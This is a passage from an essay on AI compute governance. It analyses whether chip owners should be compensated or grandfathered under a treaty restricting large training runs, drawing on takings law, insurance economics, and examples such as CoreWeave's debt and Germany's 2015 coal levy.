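Kaplow then argues that a loss is the same to a private owner whether it comes from a flood, a competitor or a new law. If the new law is a good one, people should invest less when they see it coming. For example, the more likely a product is to turn out harmful, the less firms should invest in making it. Relief weakens the incentive to invest less, and markets can already handle the risk, so he concludes that relief is usually inefficient.

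Insurance could do the same for the chip in the earlier worked example, which has a 20% chance of losing $12,000 of its value. A break-even insurer would charge $2,400 for full cover. At that price, a buyer could remove the risk but would still decline to buy the chip, which is the efficient choice. Free compensation removes the same risk but makes the chip look worth buying.

Partial relief has the same problem. Suppose insurers cannot observe everything an owner does, so they would sensibly cover only half of a loss. If the government pays half instead, the owner can still buy private cover for some of the rest. The owner then has more cover than is efficient, and the insurer's premium does not include the half that taxpayers will pay. Kaplow finds a different distortion when a government helps only the uninsured. A chip owner who expected the government to pay half the loss would give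 up $1,200 of expected help by buying the $2,400 policy, and might go without insurance.

Kaplow applies the same reasoning to gains. A treaty could benefit some firms, such as those that own secure data centres with room for other people's chips. If firms expected the government to tax these gains away, they would have less reason to prepare. Kaplow gives the example of research that becomes more valuable when a terrorist threat grows. If the government then subsidises only newcomers, firms lose the reward for starting early. The chip equivalent might be a company that develops monitoring equipment before any treaty requires it. If a government compensated the losers and let the winners keep their gains, chip buyers could profit from a treaty but would be protected from losses.

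The argument depends on the new rule being desirable, and many people would dispute that a consolidation treaty is. But part of the argument holds even if the treaty is a mistake. Kaplow points out that a building flattened for a highway is lost whether or not the highway was a good idea. Similarly, a treaty would reduce a chip's value even if the treaty was unnecessary, so a buyer who expects one should still take that loss into account. An opponent of the treaty could reply that chips benefit people other than their owners before the treaty takes effect, and that buyers already purchase too few.

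The argument can also go further than denying compensation. If a product was harmful all along and the government only found out later, Kaplow thinks the efficient policy may be to charge producers for the earlier harm as well. That reasoning would justify charging the owners of unmonitored clusters if the clusters were already endangering the public before a treaty. There would be no earlier harm to charge for if the danger came only from later, more capable AI systems.

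Graetz was less strict. He thought relief made most sense when losses were large, and that delaying a rule or phasing it in was often better than exempting existing assets. The example chip loses 60% of its remaining value, so its owner would have a fair claim under his test. When a rule bans something harmful, however, Kaplow ranked cash above exemption and exemption above delay. Cash at least lets the harmful activity stop on the first day. For a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs, I think this is a strong reason to prefer cash to a long delay.

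### Compensation as public insurance

Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld, who developed the land model with a third co-author, argued for compensation in the *California Law Review* in 1984. *Uncompensated Takings*, a later article in the *Texas Law Review*, summarises their view that compensation works like insurance, with taxes as the premiums. Kaplow reports that they favoured compensation because of the risk to owners, and criticises them for playing down compensation's effect on incentives. He criticises the land model, by contrast, for largely ignoring risk.

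Both sides accept the comparison with insurance, so they mainly disagree about whether private markets can provide it. Kaplow describes several ways they might fail:

- Owners may know more about their own risk than insurers do. If the riskiest owners are the keenest to buy, premiums rise, safer owners leave, and the market can collapse. Economists call this adverse selection. Kaplow thinks it is rare for legal changes, because a new rule usually applies to everyone.
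- Private cover has to be arranged in advance for every owner, while a government only has to process claims if the rule arrives. This favours the government when the rule is unlikely.
- People may underestimate a risk and buy too little cover, as many do with floods.

Even then, Kaplow often prefers compulsory insurance at a proper price to free compensation, because owners would still pay more for taking more risk. The case for free compensation is therefore strongest when an owner would lose a large part of their wealth, cannot share the loss, cannot buy insurance that the government could provide, and would not buy many more chips because they expect compensation.

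A rough calculation shows how these conditions interact. A standard approximation puts the cost of bearing a risk at

½ γ q(1−q) L² / W

where L is the possible loss, q its probability, W the owner's wealth, and γ a measure of how much the owner dislikes risk. The loss is squared, so splitting it among many people makes it much cheaper to bear.

Suppose one person with $40 million owns a firm with 1,000 of the example chips and would lose $12 million under a treaty. If γ is 2, a moderate value, the 20% risk of a treaty costs the owner $576,000 on top of the expected loss, or $576 per chip. (The approximation is somewhat low for a loss this large.) Suppose also that full compensation would lead the firm to buy 8% more chips. The waste on the 80 extra chips would range from almost nothing to $2,400 each, for a total of about $96,000. Full compensation would then be much better than none, because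 this waste is far smaller than the $576,000 cost of the risk.

Partial compensation is better still. If it covers a share r of the loss, the cost of risk falls to (1−r)² of its original level, while the waste is r² of its maximum. The total is lowest when

r = R / (R + D)

where R is the cost of risk without compensation and D is the waste with full compensation. For this owner, the best relief share is 86%.

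Now suppose the same firm belongs to 10,000 shareholders with $1 million each. A treaty would cost each of them $1,200, and bearing that risk costs them only about 23 cents each, or $2,300 altogether. The best relief share falls to about 2%, solely because more people share the loss.

### Doubts about the size of the hazard and the duty to pay

*Uncompensated Takings* defends compensation on other grounds. It argues that moral hazard is negligible for land, because waste occurs only if an owner makes an expensive improvement, the improvement was a bad investment given the risk, and the government then takes the land. Few plots meet all three conditions. Owners also can't estimate the risk precisely. In the article's example, a $4,000 improvement would return $5,000 if the government leaves the land alone, and nothing otherwise. The improvement is worthwhile at a 15% chance of a taking and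 wasteful at 25%, but hardly any owner could tell a 15% chance from a 25% one.

Chip buyers have a similar problem. The example chip is worth buying if the chance of a treaty is below about 17%, and no firm can confidently distinguish 10% from 20%. The hazard remains, though, because if many firms make rough guesses, some will guess high and cancel an order, and the promise of full compensation would remove their reason to cancel. The hazard is negligible only if buyers ignore the possibility of a treaty altogether, as most may well do in late 2026.

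The other conditions apply less well to AI chips. Governments take very little land, but a treaty would affect nearly every large cluster. A landowner who expects a taking can build on another plot, whereas a chip buyer may have nowhere safe to go if most major states join. The article also notes that the literature against compensation offers few real examples of overbuilding. The houses in Liuzhou and the waste-gas factories are examples, though in those cases people expected to be paid more than they spent.

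The article points out that governments generally don't compensate owners for lost profits, so an owner who expects a taking still has a reason to build elsewhere. This point is stronger for chips than for land. A company that buys chips to train a new model would lose the model's profits under a treaty, and payment for the hardware would not cover that loss. The company would still have a good reason to avoid having a half-finished cluster when the treaty takes effect.

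The article's main argument is about fairness. If someone takes a carton of milk from a shop without paying and a bystander pays for it, the shopkeeper has lost nothing, but the person who took the milk has still done wrong. Likewise, when a community takes someone's land for its own benefit, an insurer's payment cannot settle what the community owes. The community may take what it needs, but it must not impose more loss than necessary, and it can usually afford to pay.

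The article gives priority in compensation to losses that produce the public benefit over losses that are side effects. A town has to take land to build a park, while a roadside café's loss of customers to a new motorway does nothing to make travel faster. Under a consolidation treaty, the ban on large training runs would itself produce the safety benefit, so the part of a chip owner's loss caused by the ban seems closer to the landowner's loss than to the café's. But the article covers only the taking of tangible property and leaves regulation open, so its argument would apply most directly if a government forced owners to sell, and would be only a suggestive analogy if owners kept their chips under inspection. It also leaves open who "the community" is when the treaty protects people in every country but only some governments have chip owners to pay.

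In *Legal Transitions* (2003), Adler grants, for the sake of argument, that governments should judge transition rules only by their effect on people's well-being, but he questions whether this always gives an answer. He imagines an official deciding whether to fine people for past conduct that a new regulation forbids. The fines would hurt some people, while others would escape injury because firms, expecting fines, had taken more care. Adler says he doesn't know whether the outcomes with and without fines can be ranked. If they can't, the official may choose either. Compensating chip owners seems easier to assess, because it mostly changes who has the money. The difficulty would return if the extra chips bought in expectation of compensation also raised the risk of a disaster.

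Adler adds that anyone who cares about how well-being is distributed should distinguish bad luck from imprudence. On that view, a firm that bought chips before anyone discussed a treaty has a better claim to compensation than one that bought them during the negotiations.

Hasen objects to the comparison between laws and floods. He argues that Graetz, Kaplow and their successors treat legal change as a natural fact, and that the older view, which gave weight to people's reliance on the law, explains real practice better. Under that view, relief was appropriate when a government repealed a rule that had encouraged people to act. Some chip owners could say they were encouraged in this way. Texas, for example, expanded its sales tax exemptions for large data centres in 2015, and its comptroller put the cost at $9 billion over six years, according to Mint. Graetz would answer that investors respond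 to such incentives knowing that a government may withdraw them. That seems right for a tax break, but less so if officials had urged a firm to build while privately preparing to restrict it.

### A large cloud company and an indebted one

Kaplow emphasizes that new rules often fall on large companies with many owners. If Microsoft made up 5% of someone's savings and a treaty cut its value by a tenth, that person would lose 0.5% of their savings. The company can also absorb a shock. Mint reports that Microsoft spent $45 billion on capital investment in the September quarter and still had cash left over. The day after announcing its results, it sold $25 billion of debt. The insurance argument gives almost no reason to compensate a company like this.

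CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is in a much weaker position. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Bonds it issued that month at a yield of 9.675% were trading at about 15% by mid-October. The price of insuring its debt implied a 60% chance of default, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026) reports that the company lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter, and that its managers said they would not issue more unsecured bonds at current yields.

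These prices reflect doubts about debt and AI revenue rather than fear of a treaty. But they show that investors would charge CoreWeave far more than Microsoft to take on another large risk. Other small cloud firms were also struggling. Mint reports that the Australian firm Firmus withdrew its plan to sell shares to the public, and that Nebius's chief executive described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed".

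But CoreWeave does not have a single owner with everything at stake. Its shares trade publicly, and ABC Money reports that its co-founders have sold more than $3.3 billion in shares since March 2025. One of them, Brian Venturo, recently spent $30 million on the company's bonds, a small fraction of the more than $1.2 billion he raised by selling shares. The founders have passed much of their risk to other investors, as Kaplow's argument predicts. The remaining danger is bankruptcy, which would hurt employees and customers and could leave chips idle for a while, though another company could buy them.

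Heavy debt also changes who responds to the prospect of compensation. If a firm is likely to default anyway, its shareholders have little more to lose from a treaty, so refusing to compensate them may not restrain their chip buying much. Lenders have more reason to be careful. Suppose one lends $15,000 against the example chip, and the borrower has nothing else to repay it with. The chip is worth $20,000 without a treaty, which covers the loan, but only $8,000 with one, which leaves the lender with a $7,000 loss. At a 20% chance of a treaty, the expected loss is $1,400, or about 9% of the loan. If the government promised to pay half of the owner's loss and the lender could claim the money, the expected loss would fall to $200.

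A promise of compensation could therefore make loans cheaper for the firms that find it hardest to borrow. This would help them cope with a treaty, but it would also let them buy more chips before one. The owners who would benefit most from public insurance may also increase their purchases the most in response to it.

Private companies already provide some of this protection. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, reports that banks were preparing a multibillion-dollar loan for CoreWeave at 7%, less than half the rate its bondholders demanded, because of Meta's part in the deal. Nvidia has agreed that until April 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell, according to The Daily Upside. Their contracts would determine whether Meta or Nvidia still had to pay if a treaty restricted the chips. A treaty would also hurt both companies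 at the same time as CoreWeave, although Meta earns most of its money elsewhere.

Borrowing conditions change too quickly for a government to base a permanent rule on them. In June, a developer raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a data centre that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By October, CoreWeave's own bonds were falling sharply, though analysts thought that such firms still had other ways to raise money (Burns 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*). A rule that compensated only small or struggling owners could also distort who owns the chips. Kaplow notes that when relief favours individuals over large companies, assets tend to move to individuals, who are worse at bearing risk. Similarly, a cloud company could lease its chips from small firms that qualified for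 payment.

### A loss that hits the whole sector at once

The calculation for the 10,000 shareholders assumed that a treaty would cost them only $1,200 each, but a treaty would hit cloud companies, chip makers and AI developers on the same day. Owning shares in all of them gives little protection, as the four largest cloud firms' joint loss of about $900 billion in one day suggests. Investors can still hold assets outside AI, but AI companies now make up so much of the stock market that many investors would suffer a noticeable loss.

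If a treaty cost each shareholder $50,000 in total, or 5% of their wealth, the $1,200 from this firm would come on top of a large loss and be harder to bear. Under the same approximation, the cost of risk would rise from about $2 per chip to $192.

| Who bears the loss | Loss from a treaty as a share of wealth | Cost of bearing the risk, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One owner with $40 million | 30% | $576 |
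| 10,000 shareholders, if only this firm is affected | 0.12% | About $2 |
| 10,000 shareholders, if the whole sector is affected | 5% | $192 |

A sector-wide loss restores part of the insurance argument, because a government could spread the cost among taxpayers who own few AI shares. This would save up to $192 per chip, which could outweigh the roughly $96 per chip wasted on overbuilding. But taxes discourage work and investment. If raising each dollar costs the economy an extra ten cents, the expected payment of $2,400 adds $240 in costs, and compensation is no longer worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile for the single owner, though the best relief share would fall from 86% to about 68%. Some would also object that it is unfair to tax people who own few shares to protect those who own many.

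Private insurers would face the same shortfall as a government that funded compensation with a levy on new chips. Flood insurers can pay for damage in one place with premiums from others, but a treaty would affect all the insured chips at once. To cover the $120 billion loss on ten million of the example chips, an insurer would need $96 billion beyond its premiums. If investors wanted a return of 10% a year for keeping that money available, this would add $960 per chip each year to the $2,400 premium.

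Large companies do not need such a policy, however, because their shareholders already act as the insurer. Losing $120 billion would be painful, but those shareholders lost several times as much in a single day in 2026. Only the few owners with concentrated holdings need cover. If they had 100,000 chips between them, the total claim would be $1.2 billion, which a group of insurers could manage far more easily. I therefore think private cover for small owners is possible in principle, though I base this on theory rather than on what insurers have offered.

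An insurer would still have to estimate the chance of a treaty. *Uncompensated Takings* argues that private insurance for land would waste effort because every owner would need a separate estimate of the risk. But one estimate of the treaty risk would serve nearly all chip owners in a country. Inside information is the greater difficulty. Kaplow suggests that insurers could delay the start of cover, or briefly stop selling it, if they feared that some firms secretly knew of a coming rule. In practice, cover might disappear as soon as negotiations became serious, so an owner would have to buy it years earlier, when a treaty seemed remote.

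Kaplow also describes flood insurance that pays according to how high the water rises, whatever the damage. A chip owner could buy a similar contract that paid a fixed sum if a treaty took effect. Because the sum would be fixed, the contract would not encourage the owner to buy more chips, and nobody would have to value used hardware. An insurer could safely sell this contract to a university or a small cloud firm, but not to a government that would help decide whether the treaty took effect.

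## Whether a promise to pay, or not to pay, is believed

Buyers respond to the compensation they expect, which may differ from what a government has announced. If a government rules out payment but buyers don't believe it, they will still buy extra chips. A promise of payment that they don't believe will have little effect on what they buy.

The $30,000 chip in the earlier worked example is worth $29,600 without relief, given a 20% chance of a treaty that would cost its owner $12,000. A greater than one-in-six chance of full compensation for that loss makes the chip worth buying, even if the government has declared that it will pay nothing. A buyer who is 80% sure that the government will keep its word therefore buys the chip. If the buyer thinks a rescue would refund the whole purchase price, a one-in-eleven chance is enough.

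The declaration could still prevent some purchases. If it lowers the perceived chance of full payment from 50% to 25%, the expected payment falls from $1,200 to $600 per chip. Firms would still buy the example chip, but they would stop buying chips whose value without relief is below $29,400. If the government instead promises full payment but buyers see only a one-in-ten chance that it will deliver, the example chip is worth $29,840 to them and they don't buy it.

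### Why a government might pay after refusing

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to announce it but, when the time comes, good reason not to carry it out. Refusing to compensate chip owners could be such a policy. Before a treaty, the prospect of no compensation discourages firms from buying chips that aren't worth their cost. Once firms own the chips, refusing to pay can no longer prevent those purchases, while paying might persuade owners to declare their chips, stop lobbying against the treaty and drop their lawsuits.

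Suppose owners hold ten million of the example chips when a treaty is ready to sign. Compensating them in full would cost $120 billion, but most of that is a transfer from taxpayers to owners. If raising each dollar costs the economy an extra ten cents, the economic cost is $12 billion. A government that thinks the treaty will fail without the owners' support may decide this is worth it. Years earlier, it would also have had to weigh the chance that firms expecting payment would buy 800,000 more chips, adding $9.6 billion to the bill and perhaps some danger. By the signing, firms have already bought their chips, so the government's decision can't change how many they bought.

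Kaplow gives disaster relief as an example. A government may do best to announce that it will never help people who build in dangerous places, and then help them after a flood. It can't do this for long, because people learn to ignore the announcement. He therefore thinks a transition policy should be judged by how people behave when they fully expect it.

Governments may sign only one consolidation treaty, so buyers will have no earlier ones to learn from. They would have to judge a promise about compensation by how their government has treated other large industries in trouble. However, Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their agreement, which builds up gradually from current conditions. Under that version, if a government compensated owners for the first restrictions, they would expect payment for the next.

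Compensating opponents of a reform has drawbacks even when it ends their resistance. Kaplow discusses owners of taxi or broadcasting licences, who may have paid a lot for them and will fight any reform that opens their industry to competition. Compensation could win them over, but governments could also use it to push through bad reforms, and in practice might pay only the losers with political influence. An industry that knows it will be compensated for losing a privilege also has more reason to lobby for that privilege in the first place. Private insurance might not end lobbying against reform, because insurers facing large claims could take it over.

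To make a refusal to pay believable, a government has to make it hard to reverse. Kaplow mentions constitutional rules, laws that bind an agency, and strong social norms. None of these looks easy to apply to chips. A legislature that forbids an agency to compensate owners can lift the ban when it approves the treaty, and many voters would think some payment is fair.

### Fishing boats and expected buybacks

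Fisheries often have more boats than they need, and governments sometimes pay owners to retire some of them. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) went beyond the earlier criticism that new boats tend to replace the retired ones. They modelled what happens when owners expect a buyback and showed that it generally harms both the fishery's economic performance and the conservation of fish.

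An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A boat costs $500,000. Over its life it earns $900,000, minus $1,000 for every boat in the fishery, because the boats compete for the same fish. Anyone may enter, so people add boats until the last one only breaks even, at 400 boats. If owners expect the government eventually to pay $100,000 for each boat, they build 500. The government's $50 million is then entirely wasted, because the extra boats cut each boat's earnings by $100,000 and leave the owners no better off.

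Compensation for chips would probably waste a smaller share of the money than compensation for fishing boats. Extra chips may lower the prices existing owners can charge, but customers gain from that, whereas an extra boat in a crowded fishery mostly catches fish that others would have caught. The two cases are more alike in the harm that a treaty is meant to prevent, because each extra unmonitored chip may make a dangerous training run easier, just as each extra boat puts more pressure on the fish.

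Fishery managers can also give each owner a tradable share of the permitted catch, called an individual transferable quota (ITQ), instead of only limiting the number of boats. That should weaken the race to build, since a bigger fleet does not entitle an owner to more fish. Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that quotas cannot be relied on to remove the problem completely, and suggest combining them with taxes. For chips, the nearest equivalent might be an allocation of permitted computing plus a levy on new purchases, though nobody appears to have modelled this.

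### Buying chips to make a treaty harder to pass

Owners might also buy chips to make a treaty more costly and so less likely, as uncompensated landowners might overbuild to avoid a taking. Kaplow objects that an owner who overbuilds loses more if the government takes the land anyway. He also doubts that one owner could affect the decision, since most regulations apply to a whole class of activity.

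His second objection is weaker for chips because a few firms own so many of them. In the earlier example, a firm with a million chips bought 10,000 more and made a treaty 0.1 percentage points less likely. This saved it $12 million in expected losses, against a $4 million shortfall on the new chips. If ten firms of that size own all the chips, the purchase saves the industry $120 million, of which the buyer gets only a tenth. If the purchase had a tenth of that effect on the treaty's likelihood, it would save the buyer $1.2 million and the industry $12 million. No firm would then buy the chips alone, but all ten would gain if they could agree to share the shortfall.

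Buying chips as a form of lobbying would be fairly cheap, because the chips earn back nearly all of their price. It could also create allies, such as construction workers, power companies and lenders. But there is no evidence that any firm has bought chips for this purpose, and firms have little reason to when a treaty is as remote as it was in late 2026.

A larger industry could also make compensation more likely. Suppose a government would pay nothing if owners' total losses were $125 billion or less, but would cover larger losses in full for fear of a financial crisis. If buyers expect no payment, they buy ten million chips, the loss is $120 billion, and the government pays nothing. If they expect full payment, they buy 10.8 million, the loss is $129.6 billion, and the government pays. Either belief turns out to be correct without any single firm having to intend that result, so an announcement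 might decide the outcome if enough buyers believed it.

### German utilities and the coal levy

Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, call compensation "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy" for a similar reason. Governments may consider energy companies too big to fail, and if investors already count on payment, refusing it could cause a larger shock. They test whether investors in 2015 expected German power companies to be compensated.

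In March of that year, the German economy ministry proposed a levy on carbon dioxide from power stations more than 20 years old. It would have fallen almost entirely on plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal. Sen and von Schickfus estimate that it would have cost the power company RWE about 18% of its profits. After protests, the government replaced the levy with a plan to take 2.7 gigawatts of lignite capacity out of the market, hold it in reserve and pay the owners until the plants closed. Lawyers then questioned whether the payments would break European Union limits on state aid to companies.

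Sen and von Schickfus measured how shares in RWE and another power company, E.ON, moved in the five trading days around each announcement, compared with the movement expected from the general stock market. The table shows the average for each stage.

| Stage | Announcements in 2015 | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy without compensation | 20 March, 26 March, 19 May | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Closure with compensation | 23 May, 28 May, 24 June, 2 July | −0.7% | −1.9% |
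| Doubts about whether compensation was legal | 23 July, 14 August, 14 September | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last row are statistically significant. If the levy had surprised investors, the shares should have fallen in the first stage, and if the compensation had surprised them, the shares should have risen in the second. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that investors had expected both a loss and a payment to cover it, and reacted only when the payment was in doubt. They also show that the levy was news to electricity traders, whose trading in contracts for future delivery jumped on the day of the first reports.

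In the third stage, RWE and E.ON shares barely moved around 23 July, when parliament's research service completed an assessment that the press had not yet seen. Around 14 August, when newspapers reported the assessment, RWE fell 13.5% and E.ON did not move. Around 14 September, when the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure, RWE fell 15.0% and E.ON fell 22.0%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of doubts about compensation. RWE had published disappointing results the day before the August reports, and once Sen and von Schickfus correct for this, its fall is much smaller. E.ON's fall in September is also suspiciously large. Old lignite plants made up only 8% of its generating capacity, compared with 31% of RWE's, and none of its plants were due to be paid under the reserve plan. In the same week, the press reported a government study finding that power companies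 had set aside too little money to close their nuclear plants. To rule this out as the cause, Sen and von Schickfus compare the two companies with EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no lignite plants affected by the proposals, and find that its shares did not react. But public bodies own nearly all of EnBW and its shares rarely trade, so its share price may be slow to reflect news.

Another possible explanation is that investors ignored the levy because they expected its opponents to defeat it, which the opponents did. The legal challenge to the reserve plan would then have alarmed investors by making the levy more likely to return. In that case, they were relying on the industry's political strength rather than on a payment. Expecting either one would make a company worry less about owning assets that a new rule might affect.

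The study concerns share prices, and the plants were decades old, so it cannot show that companies built more because they expected compensation. For chips, it mainly suggests that investors may not expect a government to stick to its first proposal. If cloud companies' shares barely moved when a government proposed a treaty without compensation, investors might have expected compensation anyway, or they might not have expected a treaty. Their reaction to later news about compensation would help show which.

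### Taking too much and breaking promises

A government that convinces everyone it will pay nothing may impose restrictions that aren't worth their cost. This is fiscal illusion again. Suppose negotiators could extend a treaty to another group of chips, and that for each chip the safety benefit would be $4,000 and the owner would lose $12,000. The extension would be a mistake, but it looks free to a government that pays no compensation. If the government had to cover more than a third of the loss, it would decline the extension.

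Covering a third of the loss would also add $800 to the example chip's expected value, enough to make it worth buying. A higher relief share makes the government more careful but chip buyers less careful, which is the conflict in Fischel and Shapiro's model.

Kaplow thinks the usual argument about fiscal illusion is incomplete, because governments don't personally receive the benefits of their policies either. If they had to pay all the costs and received none of the benefits, they might do too little. A few owners with large losses are easier to organise than millions of people who each gain a little, so politicians may already give too much weight to the owners. Compensation could then lead to more takings by reducing the owners' opposition. Kaplow found little evidence on which effect is larger. He cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, which found that federal highway money tended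 to shift towards American states with weaker compensation requirements. That supports the view that having to pay makes governments do less, at least for roads.

Politicians notice losses to the largest American cloud companies. Owners in smaller countries have less protection. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to use economic sanctions if reluctant states need stronger incentives to join. They acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. But the Council would probably give less weight to a cost to a data centre in the Gulf than to the same cost in Texas or Guangdong, so fiscal illusion seems most likely where the owners are in smaller countries.

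A government can also break promises made to attract investment. Logue, in *Tax transitions, opportunistic retroactivity, and the benefits of government precommitment*, accepts that some tax changes should apply to existing investments, but makes an exception for incentive subsidies, which are tax breaks meant to encourage particular investments. He compares these to contracts. A government that withdraws such a subsidy after people have invested has acted opportunistically, and later investors will demand a "default premium" for the risk that it will do so again. He therefore argues that governments should guarantee in advance that existing investors will keep a subsidy if the law changes.

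Suppose a state offers a data-centre developer tax breaks worth $100 million over ten years. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the state will cancel the deal before the developer receives anything, the offer is worth $70 million to it on average. The state would have to offer about $143 million to influence the developer as much as a guaranteed $100 million would. A state that always meant to keep its word would then pay $43 million extra only because it couldn't prove that it would keep it.

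Kaplow's work suggests two limits to Logue's argument. A subsidy should normally end if circumstances change so that the activity no longer benefits the public. Guarantees also let a government bind its successors to policies that voters have since rejected. A government that wanted to prevent a treaty could promise chip owners generous compensation that the next government would have to pay.

How much of a subsidy a consolidation treaty could take away depends on when the state pays it. If the state paid at the start, there is little left to withdraw. Texas's exemption of data-centre equipment from sales tax is largely of this kind, because the owner saves the money when buying the equipment. The treaty would reduce the value of the chips without taking back that saving. Yearly tax reductions or a promise of cheap electricity are more exposed, because they lose their value if the data centre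 has to close. Even then, Logue's argument would directly support only continuing the subsidy, and compensating the owner for the treaty's effect on the chips would go further than that.

The government that gave the subsidy may also differ from the one that signs the treaty. In the United States, Texas granted the sales tax exemption, but the federal government would join the treaty, so Texas would not have broken its word and the federal government could say it had made no promise. A developer might find this distinction unconvincing, but it weakens the comparison with a contract. Kaplow's example of electricity companies fits the comparison better, because their regulators may have led them to build inefficient power stations before the market opened to competition.

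For the United States, the greater risk is probably that the government would refuse compensation and later give in, because the main owners are large, well organised and important to the stock market. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi own much of their planned capacity through state companies, so compensating those companies would mostly transfer money within the state. Their difficulty would be with foreign partners. If either state invited outside firms to install chips and then joined a treaty without compensating them, those firms might demand better terms for investments unrelated to AI. Kaplow notes that investors already avoid countries where they fear expropriation. He distinguishes expropriation from ordinary reform by asking whether it would be good for people to anticipate the measure. People who anticipate a ban on something dangerous usefully acquire less of it, while people who expect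 the government to seize any valuable asset invest less in everything.

### What American law would require

The Constitution makes some promises to American owners more believable than others. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, which courts define as fair market value, as Miceli and Segerson explain. Courts rarely require compensation for regulations, but occasionally a regulation reduces a property's value so much that the owner asks a court to treat the regulation as a taking. A chip owner's right to compensation would therefore depend heavily on whether the government bought the chips or restricted their use.

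If the government forced owners to sell, it would almost certainly have to pay. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it physically takes, just as it must for land. The case concerned a programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to limit supply. The growers had kept a right to any profit left from the sale of the raisins, but this did not excuse the government from paying.

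A ban on certain uses is very different. In Mugler v. Kansas (1887), a brewer had built his brewery before Kansas prohibited making alcohol. The building and machinery were worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state may forbid uses of property that it considers harmful to the public. He lost at least 75% of the brewery's value, while the example chip would lose 60%. A ban on large training runs, which a government would justify as protecting the public, resembles the Kansas law. In Horne, the Court also repeated an earlier warning that owners of personal property should know a new regulation might make it worthless. Chips are personal property, so if a regulation destroys most of the chips' value, their owners have a weaker claim than landowners would for a similar loss.

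The cases on bump stocks fall between these two. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018, the federal government classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. Owners sued for compensation, and in 2019 the Court of Federal Claims dismissed their cases, reasoning that the government was protecting the public from a danger rather than taking the devices for public use. In McCutchen v. United States (2021), an appeals court upheld the result for a narrower reason. Federal law had already banned most private possession of new machine guns when the owners bought their bump stocks, so they had never had a secure right to keep them. (The Supreme Court struck down the classification in 2024 because bump stocks did not fit the legal definition of a machine gun, and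 did not decide whether owners were due compensation.)

The narrower reason would not help a government that restricted chips, because large clusters were legal when their owners built them. The lower court's reasoning would help, even if the government ordered owners to destroy their chips. It is uncertain how far other courts would follow that reasoning.

Moving chips into a shared facility may be the hardest case to predict. Owners would keep title to their chips and could use them remotely, which makes the rule look like a regulation. But another appeals court upheld Maryland's own ban on bump stocks in 2020 partly because the law did not make owners hand the devices to the government or to anyone else. A consolidation treaty would require many small owners to hand over their chips. A court might decide to compensate them for losing physical control, even if it awards nothing for the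 ban on training.

These rules set a minimum, and Congress could always choose to pay more. They make it hard to believe an American government that says it will take chips without paying. The law mostly allows the government to restrict chips without paying, so buyers have to judge whether politicians will keep a promise to do so.

Whether the government would buy chips or restrict them could therefore affect purchases long before a treaty. If it buys the example chip for the $20,000 it would be worth without a treaty, the owner is fully compensated. But a court might accept a lower price that already reflected news of the negotiations. Until the United States says which method it would use, a buyer who sees more than a one-in-six chance of a forced sale at the full price has reason to buy the chip, even if he is certain the government would pay nothing for a restriction.

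## Exempting chips bought before the treaty

A government can protect chip owners without paying them by exempting the chips they already own from some of the new rules. An exemption needs no public funding, so it may be the easiest relief for negotiators to offer. But it can be worth more to a buyer than full compensation, because exempt chips become scarce when the treaty restricts everyone else's.

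### What a treaty could exempt

A treaty could grandfather existing chips or AI models in different ways, each of which encourages different behaviour beforehand. If it lets owners go on using their existing chips without monitoring, it rewards buying chips. If it caps the total computing capacity in use and divides it among firms or states according to their past holdings, it rewards holding many chips in the years used to set the shares. If it restricts the chips but not the models that companies had already trained on them, it rewards finishing training runs before the treaty.

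The MIRI draft applies monitoring to chips bought before the treaty as well as after it. It exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents regardless of when their owners bought them, so the exemption favours small holdings rather than early purchases.

The draft has no explicit quotas either, but it could easily lead to them. Scher and colleagues intend any limit on annual chip production to allow for "replacement of aging chips" and modest expansion for approved uses. If the Executive Council let each owner replace whatever wore out, it would in effect be setting quotas based on past holdings, and those with the most chips when the treaty began would keep their lead for as long as the limit lasted.

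### Models trained before the treaty

The draft's most generous terms are for existing models, which companies may keep running for customers however much computing went into training them. Scher and colleagues estimated that, as of mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the draft's limit for new models. Developers had published the parameters of many of these, so governments could not stop people from using them.

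Governments could still stop people from substantially improving models that predate the treaty. The draft counts any further training of these models as "post-training" and bans post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is about 3% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3, and 0.1% of the compute for a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The limit applies to each run, and the draft is unclear on whether consecutive runs count as one. However, inspectors would have to approve every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so they could refuse an obvious attempt to get round the limit.

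These rules could reward companies for training as much as possible before the treaty takes effect. Afterwards, nobody could train a new model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without a special exception, but a larger model finished the week before would stay legal indefinitely. Even a company without a giant data centre could benefit. At the draft's assumed speed per chip for a cluster of 16 H100s, 1,000 H100s could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 120 days, ten times the later limit.

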